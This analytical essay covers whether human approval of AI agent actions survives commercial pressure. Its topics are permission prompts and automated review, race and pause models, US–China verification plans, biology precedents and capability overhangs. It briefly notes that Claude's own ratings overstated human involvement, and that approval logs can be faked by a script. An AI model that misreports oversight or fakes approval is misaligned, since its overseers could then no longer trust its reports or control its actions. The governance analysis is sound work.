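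Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have by default used an automated check in place of permission prompts. In October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Before the new default, users already started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

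An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), shows how habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The data cover people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user, and may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

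Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, which seems plausible. But monitoring isn't a human step, because the agent carries on unless someone stops it, and it may do damage before then. This hardly matters for most actions, since only 0.8% of 998,481 actions sampled from the company's API appeared irreversible. Someone monitoring the agent can deal with most of the rest but may be too late to stop those few.

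In the same sample, humans had some involvement in 73% of actions. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude produced these ratings and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats them as upper bounds. The pattern is bad for safety because the kind of knowledge the programmer had about the invoices is more likely to matter in complex tasks.

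### The queue for code review

Reading finished code is a more serious form of review than approving commands, and it has held up better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they each merged. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

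Human review became the bottleneck. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is good evidence that companies don't simply drop review once it slows them down, but the company also found ways around it. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a human review that included a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

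He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. For example, the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat. If that result holds up, defenders of human review have to explain what the lost reviews had been contributing. The reviews may have prevented slower damage that the study couldn't measure, such as code that nobody understands. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on coding tools.

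Developers elsewhere report similar habits. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that, depending on the practice, 39% to 46% of respondents used AI to write review comments with a person involved, and 13% to 23% let it do so autonomously. Interviews suggested that people adopted AI review because the volume of code changes was growing.

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers still direct and review the work, and the company says human review has become a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that led to past incidents on its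 website.

### Choosing what to research

Choosing what to work on is the part of AI research that people have kept longest. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

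Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. A separate Claude judge, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better in 51% of cases for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. These numbers overstate how well the models compare with researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human chose badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. People therefore still add a good deal, although the models are improving.

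The effect on overall research speed is much less certain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which also relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The March poll probably has at least the calibration problem.

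Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research while people still do part of the work. If setting the direction takes 5% of researchers' time and AI speeds up everything else, research can become at most 20 times faster. That would be an enormous speedup with a human still in the loop. Near that limit, however, human decisions would take up nearly all the remaining time, which would make them the obvious thing to automate next.

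### What makes the human step survive

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain. Whether the human step survives seems to depend first on whether it catches expensive mistakes, and how a system asks for approval makes a large difference. Claude Code users who approve 97% of individual commands reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans give them something to judge and come up far less often. Asking for approval of the plan and again before any irreversible action would probably protect more than asking at every command. Anthropic likewise opposes rules that require approval of every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

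The difficulty of checking an agent's work may also help keep the human step in place. People can run software to see whether it works, whereas verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance can take considerable effort. Anthropic thinks this could slow the growth of trust in those fields. But people are also more tempted to cut laborious review, so difficulty alone won't preserve it.

A company has less reason to keep human review when others bear the damage from mistakes. Suppose six minutes of review prevent, on average, 18 minutes' worth of damage per job. The review is worth having. But if the company bears only a quarter of the damage and its customers or the public bear the rest, the review saves the company only 4.5 minutes, so it drops the review. Making the company liable for all of the damage reverses the decision. The law can also require human involvement directly, as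 in aviation and medicine, where regulators insist on pilots in airliners and licensed doctors behind prescriptions even when software could do much of the work.

A law that requires human review doesn't ensure that the reviewers pay attention. Gwern points to American drone operations, where the Pentagon long promised that humans would make the decisions. The air force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he sees signs that the workload was leading the pilots it had to approve decisions with little scrutiny. A requirement for human review therefore has to provide for enough reviewers, and their number has to grow with the machines' output unless people review a smaller share of it. This is expensive, particularly for a firm whose competitors don't do the same. The company that He and colleagues studied would have needed about twice as many reviewers to keep each one's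 workload constant.

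## What one developer's refusal achieves when others keep building

Suppose a leading developer is about to build a strong autonomous system but stops for 12 months instead. A rival that works independently and is four months behind carries on and builds the system. The technology arrives four months late, and a different company decides what permissions it has and who reads its logs.

If the stop lasts D months and the nearest rival is g months behind, then

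delay = the smaller of D and g

Stopping for longer than the gap doesn't add to the delay, so even a permanent refusal would gain only four months.

Most followers get some help from the leader. They can train on its models' answers, hire its staff or read about which methods worked. If a share c of the follower's speed comes from copying, and the copying ends as soon as the leader stops, the follower needs g / (1 − c) months to close a gap of g months. With a four-month gap and a share of 30%, it needs 4/0.7, or about 5.7 months.

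A leader that stops building may keep selling its existing models, in which case the follower can keep copying them and loses that help only once it has caught up. Suppose the leader stops when the dangerous system is still a year of work away. The follower takes four months to catch up and then 12/0.7, or about 17 months, to do the remaining work alone. It finishes after about 21 months, while the leader would have finished after 12, a delay of about nine months. Stopping early can therefore gain more time than stopping at the last moment, provided the followers depend on the leader.

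### How far behind the followers are

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei said in November 2026 that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research institute Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half. If China stopped too, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

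The table shows the model's results for a stop with no end date, with "a few months" taken as three months and "a couple of years" as 24.

| Who stops | Who builds next | Delay if the follower is independent | Delay if it loses 30% of its speed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American laboratory | Another American laboratory | 3 months | 4.3 months |
| All American laboratories | A Chinese laboratory | 7 months | 10 months |
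| Both countries | The next closest country | 24 months | 34 months |

The 30% is only an illustration. ChinaTalk's article cites a better estimate, from the Institute for Progress, of how much copying matters. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese laboratories make up roughly half of that by training on American models' answers, a practice known as distillation. If American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones could probably reach the same point in seven months. They would then have no newer American models to learn from, so the delay to a more advanced system might approach 13 or 14 months.

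Much of this copying targets models' ability to work autonomously. Anthropic reported in February that Chinese companies had harvested 16 million exchanges from Claude, about 13 million of them in a single campaign by MiniMax that focused on coding agents. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, but a coding agent's edits and commands usually still appear on the customer's computer. A developer that stopped offering such agents would therefore withhold something its followers value, even if it kept using them internally.

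ChinaTalk's article concludes that the United States could slow down on its own without necessarily losing its lead. Part of the argument is that capability rises slowly with computing power. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power (four doublings) is worth 13 months, giving up half of one's computing power sets a developer back a little over three months. That is better than most people in Washington assume, but it applies to a slowdown of months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is far too short for that.

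Politicians also have to be willing to give up some of their lead by slowing down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough to do that, and nobody had a clear answer. If any lead can be called too small, politicians can always justify not slowing down by saying they need to get further ahead first.

### A race in which caution costs speed

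In the lead-time model, everyone's level of caution is fixed. In a race, however, developers may cut precautions because they fear losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety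 does.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

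If this value is greater than 1, every team chooses total safety. The model has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
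| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous here. More surprisingly, so does more information, because a team that knows it is weak gambles and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. The one exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because a weak team that cuts corners is then less likely to win. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

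In this model, one team's withdrawal usually helps a little. If one of five teams with full enmity and no information withdraws, the risk falls from 80% to 75%. But all teams in the model have the same attitude to danger. In reality, a developer that refuses to build autonomous systems is probably among the more careful ones, so the remaining field would be smaller but less cautious on average. We can't determine from the model which effect is larger.

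It does show why a lead matters. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its margin over the second team divided by e. Suppose dropping all precautions would save a team 12 months (an invented figure). At full enmity (e = 1), a leader three months ahead would then choose a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. With a seven-month lead the chance falls to 42%, and with a lead of 12 months or more the leader can choose total safety. This is roughly the logic behind Amodei's wish to slow down and hold China back at the same time.

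In the model, precautions only slow a developer down. Amodei thinks competition can also reward them, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A developer that leaves the field gives up this influence. Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence, and that by being ahead it also speeds up everyone else. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in concluding that Anthropic should keep building.

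### What binds anyone so far

Rivals have not simply followed Anthropic's example. While Anthropic was delaying its next model in autumn 2026, Google released four frontier models in about a month, according to Freedom Bunker.

Employees of AI companies tried to address this problem in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter by asking for government action to slow frontier development, but the letter binds nobody, including its signatories. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support preparing for such action, though they are unsure that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. One of their conditions is that a policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries, and a single company's refusal fails that condition almost by definition.

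The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brings companies and government together, and Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to his own proposal for independent evaluators inside the companies. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that signs it can later back out without breaking the law. Amodei now asks Congress for a statute, which would bind every American developer. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that this makes the regulator a single point of failure and lets the largest companies write rules that keep others out. Those are reasonable concerns about how to write the law, but without a law, companies have only their reputations as a reason to keep their promises.

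American law would still leave China free to continue. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that President Trump gave this as his reason for rejecting a slowdown. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the American calls by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". In the essay containing the proposal Guo was answering, Amodei called for international coordination but also wanted tighter controls on chips and as large a lead over China as possible, so China had little reason to welcome a slowdown designed to keep it behind.

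The two governments have since gone further than those statements suggested. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments had already held their first official dialogue on AI two years earlier, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A hotline may keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

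### Plan A and Plan S

Two detailed proposals would put the United States and China under the same limits. One is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two countries make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the frontier. The two governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. The scenario therefore allows strong AI systems, including many that do research, under heavy supervision.

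Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two sides could make a deal without trusting each other:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can make.
2. They establish where all existing chips are, using sales records and the fact that large data centres are hard to hide.
3. They move the chips to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect.

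AI Futures estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Even if China hid the other 1.5% and used it all for dangerous AI, the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements driven by AI itself. The plan depends heavily on this estimate, and AI Futures describes its modelling of covert projects as a best guess. Some of the monitoring technology would also take another year or two to develop.

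Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, which Lifland calls Plan S, to stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially decades. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is already below current practice, since DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

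Limits on training alone would gradually become less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² after a little over four years, and so would no longer be monitored. Plan S therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

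Plan A's answer to the same problem is to publish research and finish before the technology becomes too cheap to control. Publication lets outsiders see what developers are doing, though it presumably also helps anyone running a covert project. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A explains at length how each country would see the other's computing but lacks procedures for deciding what to do with that knowledge. Seeing each other's chips would not resolve a disagreement between the two governments about whether to raise the ceiling.

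Whether either country would sign depends partly on how it sees the race. The Astral Codex Ten post predicts that China would accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. By the same reasoning, the leader has a motive to refuse. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* makes this point about a much weaker agreement, which would only require countries to declare large training runs. A leader that expects a small advantage to become permanent gains nothing by warning its rivals. It has more reason to join if it expects the advantage to be temporary or fears the technology itself.

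### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

Arms control has usually relied on something inspectors can measure. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had identical first stages, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, give no comparable sign of how it will behave.

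Large training runs are somewhat like missiles in that they are hard to hide, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Autonomy leaves no such trace, because the same model on the same chips can answer a person's questions or carry out a week-long job alone, and the two look much the same from outside the building.

| Rule | Visible evidence | What inspectors still have to establish |
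|---|---|---|
| Limit on large training runs | Chips, buildings and power supplies | What the chips computed, and whether any are hidden |
| Ban on certain AI research | A limited number of qualified people | What those people are working on |
| Ban on autonomous loops | None specific to autonomy | Whether a person made each decision and had a real chance to refuse |

Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Plan S would leave clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored, and some useful agents can surely run on those. This is why Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, they write, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures.

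Providers could log a person's approval before each action, but a script can produce such a log. The testers in Anthropic's study who let a dangerous command through would also have left valid logs.

Rules about the research loop are easier to check because most AI research uses a lot of computing power. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland proposes that companies report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. He argues that nearly every limit on research inputs needs such reports, even a delay before a company uses its own model, since the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on chips nobody monitors. For a general ban on autonomy, the reports would be necessary but far from enough, because they could show that a chip was serving customers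 without showing whether a customer's program waits for anyone's approval.

The tools for less intrusive inspection are not ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. He says he is not an expert, but his assessment is consistent with Plan A's own timetable. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more hopeful about agreements in general but sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. An autonomous drone is a clear example of an AI loop that each side would want to keep secret, even while wanting to inspect the other's.

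The nuclear test ban suggests how negotiators may handle activity that is hard to verify. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a full ban required on-site inspections, but inspectors might also spy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty that followed excluded underground tests, and both countries continued them. An AI treaty could similarly cap large training runs and leave autonomous use unrestricted. Capabilities would then grow more slowly, but developers could still run any model they already had without the human step.

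### Three pauses in biology

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They were mainly worried about creating bacteria with new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from tumour viruses. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with containment rules. Riskier experiments required stricter laboratories, and some required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Federal guidelines followed in 1976.

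This pause had unusual advantages. It covered a short list of experiments and lasted about seven months. The people who asked for it included those best able to do the work, who gave up more by complying than most of their rivals did. Few laboratories had the methods, and the biotechnology industry barely existed, whereas companies are already selling autonomous AI loops. Researchers also knew that the pause would end with a meeting to agree on safety rules.

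In the second case, the American government limited research by withholding money. After scientists had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects.

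This pause had more force than a letter because laboratories that depended on federal grants couldn't easily ignore a halt in funding. But it didn't bind foreign or privately funded laboratories. Officials also had trouble deciding which projects it covered, and exempted several that they had first stopped. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so withholding grants would hardly affect them. The closest equivalent is control over chips, which requires several countries to cooperate. Deciding what a pause covers would be at least as hard for autonomous loops, because an ordinary coding agent can easily fall on either side of a definition.

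Restraint over heritable human genome editing failed in one case and then largely recovered. An international summit in 2015 declared that creating genetically edited children would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. He had needed only a small team and a widely available technique, and no inspector stopped him. Scientists around the world condemned the work, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

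The world learned quickly of He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment, partly because he wanted recognition for it. The breach also stayed small. Edited children take decades to grow up and nobody can copy them, so there was time to punish him and strengthen the rules before many others followed. A company running an autonomous research loop would have good reason to keep it secret, and if the loop worked, each result would help produce the next. Someone who leaked the model could put it on thousands of computers in a day. A norm that is occasionally broken can still protect people from reckless embryo editing, but it would protect them much less from a strong autonomous system, because one violation may be enough to cause the harm the norm is meant to prevent.

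## How capability can build up while autonomy is held back

If every developer honoured a ban on autonomous loops, companies would still buy chips, train better models for answering questions and publish research. Once the ban ended or somebody broke it, the first strong agents could draw on all of this at once. Such an overhang can consist of computing hardware, planning ability in models that don't act, or untried agent designs.

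### Chips, plans and untried designs

Hardware is the easiest part of this buildup to count. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100 chips, and frontier labs use less than half of it. The other chips aren't necessarily idle, but their owners could switch them to training a model or running agents. A wealthy buyer, a government order, or a new method that gets much more out of the same chips would be enough to release this capacity suddenly.

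In 2024, Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a less obvious way for capability to build up. People who worried about AI had mostly expected the first agents to have little influence because they would plan badly and understand little about the world. Instead, language models became good at planning and forecasting without pursuing goals of their own. Even a crude agent could now ask such a model for a forecast and a plan. Larks called this a planning overhang. Once someone built a competent goal-directed system, it could use this existing planning ability from the start.

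Larks adds that improving a planning tool from below human level to human level does little for people, who could already plan that well, but a lot for an agent that otherwise couldn't. Improvements beyond human level help both. So safety work that makes tools more reliable could make agents more dangerous when they arrive later, unless it also helps people understand them. Larks suggests that one possible conclusion is to speed up research on agents and slow down research on planning tools.

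This argument assumes that the agent and the planner are separate systems. In 2026, companies mostly train the same model to plan and to act, so current commercial systems have little planning overhang left. But a strict tool-only rule would recreate the overhang, because it would let companies keep improving the planner.

In 2023, alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a concern about how little developers might be investing in agent design. They were spending billions on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot for overall performance, a small extra investment could greatly increase what existing models could do. He called this untapped potential "dry tinder". Once agents looked profitable, he expected companies to quickly try all the easy improvements. If existing models could already transform the economy with the right scaffold, Christiano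 thought the priority would be to notice this and slow down work on anything beyond GPT-4.

### A day now for half a day later

Christiano's argument about timing starts from the fact that developers can make each easy improvement only once. If they make it today, agents get better sooner, but a company that invests heavily in three years' time has one fewer improvement left to find. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would slow it by half a day later on, a clawback of 0.5, and was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. At 0.5, the strongest systems still arrive half a day earlier, so the speed-up reduces the total time available but shifts some of the remaining time from the present to the period when AI is powerful.

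Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much more a later day is worth. Christiano guessed that for technical safety work it is worth about two present days, partly because researchers could then study systems closer to the ones they worry about. Measured in present days,

net value of a one-day speed-up = (clawback × relative value of a later day) − 1

His central guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. Other values give quite different answers.

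| Clawback | Later day worth 1 present day | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Holding agents back by a day has the opposite value to speeding them up by a day. On the central guesses, timing alone therefore gives no reason to build agents sooner or to refuse to build them. Christiano thought the value of time for policy work was rising even faster. He considered a day in 2023 much more valuable than two days a few years earlier, and he expected that value to double several more times. With a relative value of 4, a speed-up would gain the equivalent of one present day, even at his central clawback.

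His tentative guess that better agents were good on balance also relied on a separate claim, that agents built from readable steps are safer than larger models. He was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents for the sake of safety and strongly discouraged anyone from trying, since commercial researchers would look for the same improvements anyway. He was mainly defending publishing evaluations of what agents can do, which might speed up progress as a side effect.

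### Agents are no longer neglected

The guess of 0.5 assumed that investment in agents was low. Christiano noted that clawback must average zero across all forms of progress, because speeding up everything by one day brings the strongest systems exactly one day closer. Clawback tends to be above zero in fields with little investment, since they can still expand easily later, and below zero in fields with a lot of investment. He placed software above zero and hardware well below it.

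Agents have since attracted heavy investment. Companies sell coding agents as a major product and train models to act, instead of relying on a scaffold around a model that has only learned to predict text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that the amount of capability that was easy to access but unused had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. He thought reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, had already brought out much of it. He also thought that using vastly more computation to run a model might match the performance of models 6 to 12 months ahead, but would be expensive enough to be somewhat impractical.

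Another participant in that discussion offered a rough measure of how much scaffolds still add. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, Claude 4 Opus scored 67% with little more than a command line and 74% with a better scaffold. Seven percentage points are useful to a company, but they are hardly a large reserve of unused capability. The same participant thought that METR's considerable work on scaffolds had gained less than waiting six months for developers to improve their training would have.

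Coding is probably the field where models have the least unused ability. Another participant estimated that scaffolds for running a small shop or operating a web browser had received at most a tenth of the effort that went into Claude Code. Greenblatt accepted that models might have unused ability on messy tasks, and suggested assuming, to be safe, that they could do these as well as the tasks developers train on. One critic replied that Greenblatt was too confident that little unused ability remained, because people still gain a lot from spending an hour learning to write better prompts. Another suspected that current methods will at some point fail to bring out what more advanced models can do. If so, unused ability could grow without showing up in measured performance.

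For coding agents, the clawback now seems more likely to be well below 0.5. If it is 0.1 and a later day is worth two present ones, speeding agents up by a day loses a net 0.8 present days, and delaying them by a day gains the same amount, so the timing argument favours delay on these numbers. But the clawback is low only because so many people are working on agents. If they all stopped while models kept improving, each new model would add to the untried designs. A short pause would leave little to catch up on, but a long one would recreate the conditions of 2023 with much stronger models.

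### Whether early progress slows later progress

Some people expect the opposite of clawback, arguing that early success attracts money and talent, which speed up later progress. In that case the clawback is negative, as in the top row of the table. Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against this view, though he conceded that the issue wasn't straightforward.

The launch of ChatGPT is probably the best example in its favour. According to Epoch AI, the product's success set off an investment boom, and Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. An earlier launch would presumably have brought the boom forward.

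Booms eventually run into physical limits, however. Anthropic and OpenAI can grow quickly for a few years by using a larger share of the world's AI chips, but Epoch AI thinks that continued scaling after that would require an economic transformation. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion data centre. *Slowdown After 2028*, written in May 2025, argues that without a transformative commercial success, funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's growth in training computation would then take until about 2050. Christiano had similarly reasoned that a company that buys every available chip gets an immediate boost, but that the next boost requires more chips to be made and the one after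 that requires new factories.

Both views could be right about different periods, with momentum dominating for a few years and clawback afterwards. In that case, someone who expects dangerous systems by 2028 should assume that almost none of the time lost to a speed-up will be recovered before they arrive, while someone who expects them in 2040 can count on recovering a good deal more.

### What a pause begun today would leave behind

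People also disagree about how much unused hardware there is now. The writer Anton Leicht lists a minimal compute overhang among the reasons AI is going fairly well, and concludes that a pause would risk replacing a good situation with a worse one. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* rejects much of his argument. The small size of an overhang today is a poor guide to its size after several years of continued chip production. The historical evidence is also inconclusive. AI Impacts, a research group, concluded that other technologies had not shown overhangs. One reader objected that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

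How much capability builds up depends on which activities continue. The installed computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, and Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better methods. If both rates held during a three-year ban on large training runs, computing power would grow about 12-fold and better methods would make it 27 times as effective, so the effective computing power available afterwards would be about 330 times what it was at the start.

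| What continues for three years | Effective computing power compared with today |
|---|---|
| Neither chip purchases nor algorithm research | 1 |
| Chip purchases only | 2.3³, or about 12 times |
| Algorithm research only | 3³, or 27 times |
| Both | About 330 times |

A real pause would probably slow both rates, because companies buy chips partly in expectation of better models, and researchers need large experiments to confirm some of their ideas. Allowing small experiments would keep algorithm research going, which adds to the stock of unused methods. But if researchers may also test existing models as agents, they will make the easy improvements in agent design during the pause, leaving fewer to make when it ends.

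| What a pause holds back | What piles up | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, while models keep improving | Planning ability and untried agent designs | A scaffold, or training that rewards a model for acting |
| Large training runs | Chips and better training methods | The first large run after the pause |
| Use of new methods, while chip production continues | Chips, and methods that companies know but may not use | A government or company that breaks the agreement |
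| New chips, while methods slowly improve | Relatively little, because developers use the improvements as they appear | New factories, which take years to build |

### A year of progress in two weeks

Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, would hold back new methods from about 2030 while chip production continued. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how fast an intelligence explosion would be if the deal broke down. Total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion in 2033 would therefore be 5² = 25 times faster, and one in 2040 about 5⁴ = 625 times faster. Progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

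An international body would also decide which of the published algorithms are too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones almost immediately. The number of companies and countries able to do this would grow during the 2030s. Forethought points out that how much this matters depends on how dangerous things would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the pause creates a new danger.

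These numbers depend heavily on how fast computing power is assumed to grow. The scenario assumes about fivefold growth a year until 2033. At the 2.3-fold rate of recent years, computing power would grow only 12-fold in three years. An intelligence explosion would then speed up about sixfold and take nine weeks, rather than the two weeks in the scenario.

A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes the more basic objection that some work takes time however many chips are available. An experiment that needs a week to produce a result still takes a week with more computing power. If such waiting makes up 5% of the year and everything else speeds up as Forethought calculates, then by Amdahl's law the year of progress takes 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. The second 100-fold increase in computing power therefore saves less than two weeks. Another commenter expects the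 limit to be severe for current models, because they learn deep new skills only when a developer retrains them. Even so, 32 days would be very little time for two governments to find out what had happened and agree on a response.

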